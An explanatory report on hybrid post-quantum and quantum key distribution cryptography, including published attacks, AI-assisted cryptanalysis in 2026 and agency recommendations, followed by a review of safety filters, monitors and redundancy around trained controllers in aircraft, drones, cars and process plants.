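Security auditors at Symbolic Software explain in *Hybrid Constructions Are a Safety Blanket, and That’s Fine* why many engineers accept this. An attacker can store encrypted data and decrypt it ten years later, but can't forge a signature that someone checked ten years ago. Upgrading authentication can therefore wait as long as nobody can break the classical signatures.

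### Attacks on QKD equipment

Eavesdropping on quantum key distribution should cause errors that reveal the attacker. In 2010 Lars Lydersen and colleagues showed that attackers could avoid those errors by taking control of the detectors in two commercial systems.

The detectors normally respond to single photons. Steady bright light "blinds" them, so they respond only to much stronger pulses. The attacker measures each photon from the sender and passes on the result as a pulse just strong enough to trigger one detector. If the receiver has chosen the same setting as the attacker, that detector clicks. If not, the pulse splits between two detectors and triggers neither. The attacker therefore knows every bit the receiver records, and the error rate looks normal.

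According to Alotaibi and colleagues, manufacturers have countered such attacks case by case. A newer type of QKD puts the detectors at a midpoint that neither side has to trust. This rules out attacks on detectors but still relies on light sources that work as intended. It has reached 404 kilometres in a laboratory, while a version that needs no assumptions about the devices' inner workings has so far covered only a few metres.

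In a true hybrid, the separate ML-KEM key would keep the session key secret during a blinding attack. Relay stations are a harder problem because they hold the keys unencrypted. China's backbone between Beijing and Shanghai has 32 nodes over about 2,000 kilometres. If a key passed through all of them, 30 would be relays, and an attacker would need to compromise only one. If each relay independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one was compromised would be about 3%.

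A corrupt relay learns only the QKD key if the PQC exchange runs directly between the two users, but it learns the keys for both layers if each relay also ends one PQC exchange and starts another.

### Systems that handle both keys

Every QKD network needs a key-management system to store keys and deliver them to applications, and that system has access to every QKD key. Some designs also combine the QKD key with other secrets there, which is convenient but exposes both layers to anyone who breaks into the system. Alotaibi and colleagues recommend combining the keys only on the device that will use them.

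A Spanish prototype shows how easily a dependence arises. Its QKD equipment was in Vigo, but the computers that used the keys were in Madrid, and the keys travelled between them over HTTPS, which is ordinary web encryption. On that journey the keys were protected only by computational security, not by quantum physics. An attacker who could break the web connection would get the QKD key without touching the quantum link. The prototype's designers acknowledge the problem and say that a production system must avoid it by placing the computers next to the QKD nodes.

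A stolen signing key can also expose both layers if a computer uses it for both exchanges.

The processor is another shared part. A side channel is a physical trace of a secret, such as the time a calculation takes. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues found that several implementations of Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM, divided numbers that depended on the private key. On some processors, the time a division takes varies with the numbers, and their KyberSlash attack used this variation to recover keys on small devices within minutes or hours. The flaw affected only the PQC code, but if the same machine also stores the QKD keys, an attacker who can run software on it may be able to observe both.

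Alotaibi and colleagues compared these exposures with the existing proofs:

| Shared exposure | What the attacker may get | Do the proofs cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped key identifiers | Session key | Yes, for two protocols |
| Corrupt relay | QKD key, or both if PQC ends there | No |
| Corrupt key-management system | QKD key, or both if it combines them | Partly |
| Weak authentication inside the QKD system | QKD key | Most proofs assume it away |
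| Attack on a QKD device | QKD key | Effect only |
| Side channel on a shared computer | PQC key, possibly both | Effect only |
| One faulty random number generator | Both | No |
| One dishonest supplier | Both | Effect, in part |
| Silent fallback | Drops one layer | Partly |

"Effect only" means that the proof allows the attacker to learn a key but doesn't model how. A proof can let an attacker steal one QKD key and still guarantee the rest, but a real break-in at a key-management system exposes thousands of keys at once. The only exposure that any proof fully covers is the swapping of identifiers, which is a flaw in the protocol's messages. Operators have to deal separately with the exposures that come from buildings, computers, suppliers and staff.

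### Testbeds that combined PQC with QKD

There is little field evidence on how PQC and QKD fail together, partly because many networks cited in the literature on hybrids never combined them. The survey by Alotaibi and colleagues makes it possible to sort them:

| Network or trial | Role of PQC |
|---|---|
| Berlin | Extra source of keys, and protection for key management |
| Eindhoven | One of three key sources in TLS and two other protocols |
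| Toshiba prototype | Key combined with QKD on commercial hardware |
| Vigo and Madrid prototypes | Key combined with QKD in TLS and IPsec |
| Madrid metropolitan network | Part of a hybrid version of TLS |
| Jinan | Authentication only |
| Singapore, 46 kilometres | None (QKD with Diffie–Hellman) |
| Beijing–Shanghai backbone | None reported in 2021 |

The Singapore trial, whose stored keys could bridge a long interruption, therefore provides no evidence about combining QKD with PQC. Alotaibi and colleagues found no peer-reviewed data on security incidents, availability or cost for any hybrid of the two. The lack of reported break-ins is weak evidence of safety, since most of these systems were small and ran briefly, and few attackers had a reason to attack them.

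### Attacks that AI systems found in 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme. The Hacker News (2026) describes HAWK as the only lattice scheme among nine candidates in the third round of a newer NIST competition. The attack built on earlier work by two researchers, who had shown that a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice would roughly halve the size of the problem an attacker has to solve. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), the model recovered two working keys for a small practice version of HAWK in a few hours on one server. A separate team using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 attacked HAWK with a different mathematical method. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme.

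No deployed system used HAWK. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the attack doesn't carry over to Falcon, a related scheme that relies on a different hard problem. Two schemes in the lattice family can therefore fail separately.

The same release included a better attack on a weakened form of AES, the cipher that most hybrid systems use to encrypt the data. The attack breaks 7 of the 10 rounds of AES-128 and needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, far more than an attacker could obtain in practice. But AES uses the key that the combiner produces, so a complete break of AES would expose the data no matter how many sources went into that key.

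The lattice attack that Anthropic published in November is closer to the deployed standards, because it uses the algebraic structure that makes ML-KEM and ML-DSA efficient. *KI und Kryptografie* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that, on a quantum computer, the attack solves some problems with this kind of structure in quasi-polynomial time, which grows much more slowly than exponential time as the problems get larger. Latacora's *The post-quantum right answers for December 2026* (2026) notes that the speed-up appears only for problems much larger than those in the standards. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that three other papers Anthropic released at the same time support the security of lattice cryptography.

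A few days later, on December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, but said the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. The older mathematics may therefore have more weaknesses than were previously known.

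Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the algorithms the NSA wants replaced that the weakness is in 256-bit elliptic curves, including X25519. Latacora's engineers agree. But Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST's statement does not make clear whether an attack would need a quantum computer. As Soghoian understands it, the people who know the details have promised to keep them secret.

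If Valsorda is right, the roles have reversed since 2022, when the old layer protected Chrome's data as the new one failed. Now ML-KEM would protect connections if X25519 failed. Engineers could not have picked the safer layer by its age, because Rainbow and the lattice problem behind ML-KEM both date from 2005. According to Symbolic Software, so does the curve behind X25519.

The sessions from the 2019 experiment would be in a worse position. Their SIKE layer was broken in 2022, and their X25519 layer would have been broken in 2026. Anyone who had kept a recording of a session could then try to decrypt it, even though the two breaks came four years apart.

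AI could also act as a shared cause for every layer based on mathematics, even when the layers rely on unrelated problems. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that AI turns out to be very good at this kind of work, in which case each of two problems falls with probability 0.3. Otherwise, each falls with probability 0.01. The chance that a particular one falls is

0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.039

and the chance that both fall is

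0.1 × 0.3² + 0.9 × 0.01² ≈ 0.0091

That is six times the 0.0015 that independence would give. These probabilities are invented, but any uncertainty about how good AI will become at cryptanalysis also raises the chance of both layers breaking above the independent figure, because AI's skill affects the security of both. The second layer still helps a lot in this example, since both problems are broken less than a quarter as often as one is.

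This strengthens the case for adding a layer that doesn't depend on public-key mathematics, such as QKD or a secret shared in advance. A mathematical discovery can't change the physics that QKD relies on. But a QKD system that uses ML-DSA for authentication still depends on public-key mathematics, and AI may also help attackers find flaws in detectors and key-management software.

### What the agencies recommend

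National agencies disagree about whether PQC needs to be combined with classical cryptography. Germany's BSI and France's ANSSI recommend using the new key-exchange methods only together with established ones for now, because the new mathematics and its software have had less scrutiny. They make an exception for signatures based only on hash functions, because these rely on older and better-understood assumptions.

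The US National Security Agency (NSA) has long taken the opposite view for systems that handle classified information. It has expressed confidence in ML-KEM and ML-DSA on their own, and has treated a second algorithm as added complexity that operators would later have to remove. Its rules require the largest versions of both algorithms. A larger version is a good defence against gradual improvements in attacks, but SIKE shows that it may do little against a new kind of attack. The attack that broke SIKE took one hour at the lowest security level and 21 hours at the highest.

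The NSA softened this position in its December 2 advisory, which tells operators who need a hybrid key exchange to follow the published internet standard. Valsorda reads this as permission to use X25519 with ML-KEM, because that is the most widely available option. Valsorda also takes the change as a sign that the NSA's earlier objection was about simplicity. The agency apparently wants operators to adopt ML-KEM as fast as possible, and a hybrid is the quickest way to do that. The change doesn't mean the agency now thinks ML-KEM needs to be paired with another algorithm.

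There is much less disagreement about QKD. According to Alotaibi and colleagues, agencies in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden all advise against using it as a replacement for PQC. The agencies cite its need for special hardware, authentication and trusted relays, the gap between security proofs and real devices, and the lack of a route to certification. In a joint paper, the four continental agencies accept QKD as an addition to PQC.

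Renato Renner and Ramona Wolf replied to the NSA in 2023 that some of these objections are unjustified and that others will probably disappear as the technology improves. They have been partly right about certification, since the BSI has now certified a first commercial QKD module. The objection about relays remains strong for any network longer than a single link. The agencies' criticisms matter less for a hybrid than for QKD alone, because a flawed QKD layer leaves the PQC layer intact as long as the two are properly separated.

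### Whether complexity does more harm than good

A second algorithm also adds code, which leads to more mistakes. Symbolic Software's auditors say that most failures they see occur around the cryptographic algorithms rather than inside them, for example in the code that stores keys, formats messages or chooses an algorithm. A hybrid doubles the number of components in those places. When the auditors tested 15 implementations of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, they found two minor departures from the standard and no security flaws.

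Documented bugs support only part of this objection. New code did bring a new flaw in KyberSlash, and again in 2024, when Antoon Purnal showed that a popular compiler had turned carefully written ML-KEM code into machine code that leaked the key through its timing. But both flaws exposed only the ML-KEM secret, so X25519 would still have protected a hybrid connection. A connection that used ML-KEM alone would have lost its protection.

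Other failures come from PQC itself. When Chrome turned on hybrid key exchange by default in 2024, some servers and firewalls dropped connections because the browser's opening message had become too long for a single packet. The ML-KEM public key accounted for 1,184 bytes of that message and the X25519 key for 32, so removing the classical layer would barely have shortened it.

The bugs that do count against hybrids are those in the parts that join the layers, such as an unprotected key identifier or a silent fallback. The second algorithm is worth adding if

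P(one layer breaks and the other holds) > P(the joining code exposes both)

Practical attacks in 2022 broke two of NIST's fifteen third-round candidates (13%). The chance that ML-KEM will be broken is presumably much lower, because it survived the same scrutiny, but even if it were 1%, the joining code would be unlikely to carry a greater risk. In TLS, that code does little more than concatenate two secrets and pass them to a key-derivation step that browsers already had. The auditors themselves conclude that the benefits of hybrid key exchange outweigh its drawbacks.

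They are less convinced by hybrid signatures, because someone who learns to forge signatures later can't change past exchanges. That argument assumed that classical signatures would hold until quantum computers arrive. If 256-bit curves are already weak, authentication becomes urgent too. Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys on one such curve in March 2027, according to *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). Valsorda recommends that users of OpenSSH, a tool for logging in to remote computers, switch to keys that combine ML-DSA with an elliptic-curve signature.

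The complexity objection is strongest against QKD, which adds optical hardware, a key-management system, an interface for fetching keys and often a chain of relays. In the prototype with equipment in Vigo and Madrid, setting up a connection took 300 to 350 milliseconds, compared with 13 to 18 for PQC alone, mostly because of the time spent fetching keys. Any of the added parts might also give an attacker a way to reach both layers. An operator who can't isolate these parts from the PQC system would probably gain more from a second post-quantum KEM based on different mathematics. One example is HQC, which NIST selected in 2025 and which relies on error-correcting codes instead of lattices.

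## What tests, accidents and plant practice show about layered controllers

Anyone can try to break a published encryption scheme, so cryptographers soon have a public record of failures. Engineers have much less evidence about trained controllers with safety layers, and most of it comes from short tests in carefully chosen conditions. They have longer records for safety layers around human pilots, ordinary software and chemical plants.

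### Trained agents in a fighter jet

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified so experimental software can fly it. In 2023 trained AI agents flew it in mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the programme made 21 test flights and that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

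Two safety layers backed up the AI agents. The first was a set of automatic "safety trips" from the late 1990s. They monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot on board. The pilot is the second layer, and can also disconnect the AI without waiting for a trip.

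The layers share the airframe and control surfaces, but the pilot can look out of the window, so a faulty sensor would not necessarily mislead both.

The safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. Kohler gives no figure for the automatic trips, so the total number of interventions is unknown. Twenty-one flights are also too few to show that the agents rarely need rescuing. Even if every flight had included a dogfight, agents that needed rescuing on 13% of flights would have had about a 5% chance of completing all 21 without help.

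In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) planned a test with one more layer. A neural network would fly a wingman aircraft into formation, a safety filter would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside a permitted area, and the safety trips and safety pilot would remain as backups. The plan allowed flights only by day, in clear weather and with no other traffic nearby, the conditions in which a human pilot is most useful as a layer.

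Their method looks for commands that can be dangerous even if no part is broken. A command may come in the wrong situation, come too early or too late, last too long or end too soon, or not come when the aircraft needs it. A filter can therefore appear in the analysis as a hazard even if it works exactly as designed.

Trained agents have continued to fly the X-62A. In February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced that one had flown missile-evasion manoeuvres, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force's X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin's Tactical AI* (2026).

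### A racing car that mostly drove on its backup

Musau and colleagues counted how often a safety layer overruled four trained controllers on their one-tenth-scale car. The car had no collisions in 80 runs on a real track, but the trained controllers drove the car only 9% to 26% of the time on average, depending on the controller and settings. A simple backup program that steers towards gaps did most of the driving.

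At 1 metre per second on tracks without obstacles, the trained controllers were in charge for these shares of the time:

| Trained controller | Simulated car | Real car |
|---|---|---|
| Camera network that imitated another driver program | 79% | 9–10% |
| Lidar network that imitated another driver program | 95% | 14–18% |
| Lidar network trained by trial and error | 11% | 10–13% |
| Simple lidar formula trained by trial and error | 50% | 20–24% |

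The drop happened mainly because the real track was narrower. Most of it was less than a metre wide, while the simulated track was at least 2 metres wide. The decision module predicted the path one second ahead using a fixed steering angle. On a narrow, winding track, that path often runs into a wall, even if the controller would have turned in time.

These runs show that the layer's calculations were fast enough for a small on-board computer, which missed fewer than 2% of its deadlines on average. They provide much less evidence about whether the layer can keep a trained controller safe in a difficult situation, because the real track had no obstacles. Zero collisions in 80 runs is also compatible with a true collision rate of up to 3.7%, at 95% confidence.

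The simulated runs were harder because half of them included six traffic cones. The car collided 93 times in 1,440 runs. More than half of those collisions happened at the highest speed with the two imitating controllers, and Musau and colleagues later eliminated this group by making the decision module look further ahead. They had originally set it to look one second ahead because the real car could stop in that time, but the simulator modelled friction differently. The backup controller was also unverified, so the car could enter a state from which no command could prevent a collision.

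Shield AI, a defence company, has tested a similar arrangement in the air. *Resilient Shield* (Logan, 2025), the company's own account, describes an August 2025 flight in which its AI software planned a route into simulated terrain and a separate layer intervened to prevent the impact. In November the company tested two protections together on a light aircraft. With traffic to the right and terrain ahead, the aircraft turned left and climbed. The layer located the traffic from the positions that other aircraft broadcast, so it could not have detected an aircraft that broadcast nothing. The company plans to address this limitation next. Logan gives no intervention rates.

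### A safety filter against a hostile pilot

The X-62A has also flown with a safety filter based on barrier functions, but with a human pilot as the untrusted controller. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 test scenarios over five flights in September 2024. The filter enforced limits on altitude, position and g-force, and the pilot tried to break them.

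Their filter, Guardrails, mixes the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre, a level turn away from the boundary:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

The weight λ is close to 0 far from a limit and rises to 1 at the limit. Suppose the pilot commands a roll of 40 degrees per second towards a forbidden area, the backup commands 10 degrees per second away from it, and λ is 0.8. The combined command is 0.2 × 40 − 0.8 × 10 = 0, so the aircraft stops rolling.

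The aircraft stayed within its altitude and position limits in every scenario. A pilot who attacks the limits is a harder test for a filter than a network that rarely approaches them, and it resembles the assumption in the safety proofs that the controller may output anything. The flights also revealed three weaknesses:

- The g-force exceeded its limit of 4 by fractions of a g. The filter restricted the commanded g-force, and the real control surfaces responded in a more complicated way than its model predicted.
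- Near the altitude limits the aircraft bounced gently up and down, as control shifted back and forth between the pilot and the backup.
- The aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests. Nothing in the filter prevented this, because its model left out changes in airspeed and its specification contained no limits on pitch or angle of attack.

The filter and the pilot's commands also shared a path. One module supplied the filter with the aircraft's state and translated the filter's output for the flight controls, so a fault in that module could have made the filter fail even if its mathematics were sound. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* reports no flights with a neural network in control. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combines a neural network with a related filter, but only on a simulated X-62A.

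### Monitors that rely on the autopilot

NASA tested a larger set of monitors on an eight-motor drone flown by an ordinary commercial autopilot. *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities* (Ancel, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes 61 flights in which the safety layer only recorded what it would have done, followed by 54 in which it could act. The monitors tracked the battery, motors, satellite navigation, radio link, distance to buildings and number of people below.

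The monitors ran on their own computers and were largely separate from the autopilot, but the layer could respond only by ordering the autopilot to hover, fly to a landing site or land at once. If the autopilot had lost control of the drone, those orders would have achieved nothing. Ancel and colleagues acknowledge that a full system would need an independent backup controller.

In one flight the layer intervened four times, and in another it responded to six hazards. These counts can't be turned into a rate, because the engineers had placed virtual buildings and crowds along the route to trigger the layer. A human pilot also took over after each intervention.

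On the second flight, two protections interacted in a way nobody had planned, and the pilot had to intervene. The drone was approaching a virtual building, where the engineers expected the safety layer to order a hover. The signal to the ground station weakened first, and the autopilot's own emergency routine started flying the drone towards a landing site. The pilot disconnected the safety layer, made the drone hover and waited for the signal to recover. No harm resulted, but the safety layer and the emergency routine had different responses to overlapping problems.

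When several monitors raised alarms, the layer followed a fixed ranking that put landing at once ahead of hovering. At one point the drone was between two virtual buildings and above a dense virtual crowd, so it began to descend. The tests checked whether the software issued the command the ranking prescribed, not whether landing there was a good idea.

### Three monitors for a taxiing aircraft

Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, used several monitors for the same quantity. In its demonstration, a neural network estimated from camera images how far an aircraft was from the centre line of a runway or taxiway, and this estimate guided the steering. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes three monitors that estimated the same distance without neural networks:

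- The GPS monitor added up measured velocities.
- The vision monitor looked for the painted line with conventional image processing.
- The inertial monitor added up measured accelerations.

A selector chose the estimate with the highest confidence, and another module then let the aircraft continue, slowed it or stopped it. The engineers generated both modules from formal specifications, along with proofs that the modules met those specifications. A fourth monitor checked whether the images fed to the network resembled its training data, which helped the aircraft resume after a temporary stop.

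To provoke errors, the engineers trained one network only on morning images and tested it at four in the afternoon. They trained another only on afternoon images and tested it at noon. The monitors intervened in both cases. Collins Aerospace says the demonstration used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform and a simulated defect in the learned component. Cofer does not report how many times the monitors intervened or whether a real aircraft took part.

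The three estimates came from different sensors but were not fully independent. A sideways velocity error of 0.1 metres per second puts the GPS estimate 6 metres off after a minute, so the vision monitor periodically reset it. The inertial monitor took its starting point from one of the other two. If the vision monitor mistook a line painted 10 metres to the side for the centre line, the reset would copy this error to the GPS estimate, and the inertial monitor might then start from it too. The three could then all agree on the wrong position. The network and the vision monitor also shared a dependence on camera images, so a dirty lens could mislead both.

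Cofer also questions whether engineers can always build monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. They probably can if the task is to find the position of a painted line, but a monitor that has to recognise a pedestrian would usually need a network of its own.

In most of these tests, that question did not arise:

| Test | In control | How the safety layer located the danger |
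|---|---|---|
| Racing car | Trained controllers | Stored positions of walls and cones |
| Shield AI's August flight | The company's AI software | Simulated terrain |
| Guardrails | Human pilot | Preset boundaries |
| NASA drone | Ordinary autopilot | Stored positions of buildings and crowds |
| Collins taxiing | Deliberately flawed networks | Camera, GPS and inertial estimates |

Engineers had already loaded the obstacles' positions into the safety layer, so it couldn't overlook them. The tests therefore provide evidence about predicting motion, switching control and acting in time, but very little about the shared failure that most threatens a car in traffic, in which the controller and the safety layer both fail to see the same thing.

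### Ground collision avoidance in service

Some fighter jets fly with an automatic ground collision avoidance system, which compares the predicted flight path with the terrain and, if a crash is imminent, rolls the aircraft level and pulls up. According to a NASA account, the system was introduced in the US Air Force's F-16s in 2014–15 and in the F-35 in late 2019, and had saved nine lives by the time the account was written.

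The untrusted controller here is a human pilot, so the record does not show how well the system would supervise a neural network. The pilot and the system also fail for unusually different reasons. For example, high g-forces can make a pilot lose consciousness without affecting the system's terrain map. If a neural network steered by the same map and position estimate as the safety system, an error in either input could affect both the network and the system.

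### Ariane 501

Accident investigations have documented shared causes more thoroughly than these tests have. None of the three accidents discussed here, a failed rocket launch and two airliner crashes, involved a trained controller.

Ariane 501 was the first flight of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket, in June 1996. Two inertial reference units with identical hardware and software measured its motion, one active and the other running as a spare. About 37 seconds after the main engine ignited, a number related to horizontal velocity exceeded 32,767, the largest value that the 16 bits reserved for it could hold. The active unit's software treated the overflow as a hardware fault and shut the unit down. The spare had already shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then processed the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles, and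 the rocket broke up.

The inquiry board found that the faulty calculation had no use after lift-off on Ariane 5. Engineers carried it over from Ariane 4, whose horizontal velocity built up much more slowly, so the number had never grown too large. The board also criticised planning only for random hardware failures. A spare unit works well against these, because two units rarely wear out at the same moment, but it doesn't protect against a design error that both units contain.

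The accident also shows why a record of safe operation may not carry over to a new machine. This shared cause had almost no chance of occurring on Ariane 4's trajectory but was practically certain to occur on Ariane 5's. An engineer who moves a proven safety filter from a slow vehicle to a faster one could make the same mistake.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too large. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, and 346 people died in two crashes. Indonesian investigators found that the sensor in use during the first crash read about 21 degrees higher than the other.

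Boeing relied on the pilots as the second layer, assuming in its safety assessment that they would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted movement of the tail. But the false readings from one sensor both caused the dangerous commands and distracted the pilots. They set off a stall warning and made the speed and altitude displays on the two sides disagree. Pilots make more mistakes when several alarms sound at once, so multiplying the probability of a sensor fault by their usual error rate would have greatly underestimated the chance of both layers failing.

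The revised MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they differ too much. The software can't determine which of the two is wrong, but turning MCAS off is acceptable because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. This solution is harder to apply to a car's emergency braking filter, because switching the filter off when its two distance sensors disagree could cause a collision. The filter has to use the shorter distance or check a third sensor instead.

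### Dissimilar flight computers

Some airliners use different computers to avoid an Ariane-type failure. The Airbus A320 has two kinds of main flight-control computer, with different processors and separately written software. The Boeing 777 has three primary flight computers, each with three channels that use different processors. Boeing used the same source code for the channels but translated it with different compilers.

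These designs guard against different shared causes of failure. A flaw in one processor or compiler should affect only some of the 777's nine channels, but a mistake in the source code can affect all of them. Separate software, as on the A320, also offers some protection against coding mistakes, although the experiments on separately written programs suggest this protection is far from complete.

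Dissimilar computers might have saved Ariane 501 if the second team had reserved more space for the velocity value. They would not have helped the 737 MAX, because they would all have received the same false angle-of-attack reading.

### Separate protection in process plants

Chemical plants and refineries usually have two separate automatic systems. The basic process control system keeps temperatures, pressures and flows at their normal values. The safety instrumented system shuts down part of the plant if a measurement reaches a dangerous level. It normally has its own sensors, computer and valves, so a fault in the control system doesn't stop it from working.

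Engineers estimate the combined protection with layer of protection analysis. They start with the frequency of an initial failure and multiply it by each layer's probability of failing when needed. Suppose a control loop fails once in ten years and lets the pressure in a vessel rise. The other layers are an operator who responds to an alarm, a safety instrumented system that cuts off the feed, and a relief valve:

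0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ per year

Because the multiplication assumes independence, an engineer may count only layers that work independently of the initial failure and of one another. Suppose the control loop fails because its pressure sensor is stuck at a low reading. If the alarm uses the same sensor, the operator's response can't be counted, and the estimate rises to 10⁻⁵. If the safety instrumented system uses it too, only the relief valve remains, and the estimate becomes 10⁻³, a thousand times the original figure. The relief valve still counts because the pressure pushes it open without any sensor or software.

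This rule suits trained controllers. An engineer can treat the network as the control system whose failure starts the accident, and give it no credit as protection. The engineer then doesn't have to prove how reliable the network is in rare situations, but still has to estimate how often it will create dangerous ones. If the network fails ten times as often as the old control loop, the accident becomes ten times as frequent, even if every other layer stays the same.

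Layers that pass the check on paper can still fail together. If poor maintenance disables the safety instrumented system and the relief valve at the same time with probability 0.001, that alone adds

0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵ per year

which is ten times the original estimate. Separate sensors and computers do nothing about this cause.

### What the standards ask for

The process industry's safety standard, IEC 61511, requires this separation. The safety instrumented system has to be independent enough that the control system can't compromise it, and designers have to assess common causes of failure between the layers. They may credit an ordinary control system with at most a tenfold reduction in risk as a protection layer. IEC 61508, the general standard on which IEC 61511 is based, sets requirements for the whole life of a safety system, including its software.

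The car safety standard ISO 26262 lets designers split a demanding safety requirement between two parts and develop each to a less strict level, if they can show that the parts are sufficiently independent. The ARP4754 guidelines for aircraft have a similar rule, which considers whether the functions are independent and whether they were developed independently.

ASTM F3269 is the standard that most directly covers the arrangement tested in this section. It sets out how runtime monitors can keep an unmanned aircraft behaving safely when one of its functions is too complex to verify in the usual way. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include engineers from the US aviation regulator and Boeing, explain the reasoning behind the standard's second revision. Shield AI says it is designing its safety layer to the 2021 edition.

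According to Cofer, one aim of the standard is for the regulator to let operators change the complex function without recertifying the whole aircraft. This is reasonable for a proven safety filter but harder to justify for a monitor that engineers have measured only with the old network.

The general rules on common causes are broad enough to cover an AI coding tool that wrote two layers. IEC 61508 also has rules for software tools. Its strictest class covers tools whose output can end up in the running program, such as compilers, and a coding agent fits that description. If engineers can't show that such a tool is reliable, the standard suggests producing a second, different version of the code as one way to catch its errors. This helps much less if the same AI model writes both versions. In the experiment with coding agents, 18 of 48 programs contained the same geometrical error, even though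 they used three programming languages.

Shared training lineage is easier to overlook. The checklist for estimating the beta factor in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 covers physical separation, diversity of design and staff training, among other things. An engineer could complete it for a controller and a monitor that sit in separate boxes and come from separate suppliers without learning that both were built from the same base model. An assessor could consider this only if the suppliers disclosed it.

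Updates after delivery could make a controller and its monitor fail together, even if the two were independent when an assessor approved them. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in AI-controlled machines, treats remote updates and cloud-based training as a separate layer of the machine because they connect whole fleets to shared models. A flawed update could therefore reach both the controller and the monitor in every vehicle at once. The survey also warns against assessing accidental faults and deliberate attacks separately, since a false lidar reading can cause the same collision whether it comes from a stray reflection or an attacker's laser.

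### When an extra layer adds risk

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that safety devices can make complex, tightly connected systems more dangerous by adding unforeseen interactions. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of metal added for safety came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. The political scientist Scott Sagan later described three ways redundancy can make a system less safe. The extra parts can create a way for several parts to fail together, people can neglect a task because they expect someone else to do it, and operators can take more risk because of the added protection.

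Drone research supports part of this objection. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) examined a supervisor that briefly takes control when a conflict with other traffic develops. With a standard trained controller, interruptions of one type caused about 47% of otherwise successful missions to fail. Controllers designed for interruptions reduced that share to between 24% and 38%. The manoeuvre and the return of control can leave a drone in a situation that its controller handles badly, though a failed mission is not necessarily a crash.

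Another safety layer had the opposite effect. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a drone completed one mission in 6 or 7 of 36 attempts without its safety shield, and in 19 or 20 with it. The shield often helped fly the drone, and its barrier rule alone was active for an average of about 13 seconds per mission. An override can therefore help a weak controller finish its task as well as avoid crashes. Both results come from research experiments and don't show how often such layers help or harm in service.

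The objection and the operating record are easier to reconcile with a simple formula. Let *p* be the probability of an accident per hour without the layer, and *k* the fraction of those accidents that the layer prevents. Let *m* be the factor by which dangerous errors increase because people, or a controller trained with the layer active, come to rely on it. Finally, let *d* be the probability per hour that the layer itself causes an accident. Then

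risk with the layer ≈ m × p × (1 − k) + d

Suppose the layer prevents 90% of accidents, reliance on it doubles the number of errors, and *d* is 10⁻⁵. For an experimental controller with *p* = 10⁻³, the layer cuts the risk almost fivefold, to 2.1 × 10⁻⁴. For an established aircraft with *p* = 10⁻⁷, the same layer raises the risk about a hundredfold, to about 10⁻⁵.

Perrow's objection is therefore weak against putting a simple filter around an unproven neural network, but strong against adding a powerful automatic function to a machine that already works well. The ground collision system has saved pilots who would otherwise almost certainly have died, whereas false MCAS commands endangered aircraft that had been flying normally. As trained controllers improve, their safety layers will have to become more reliable or have less power to do harm. The 737 MAX's revised software also reduces MCAS's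 power, limiting it to movements that pilots can counter by pulling back on the control column.
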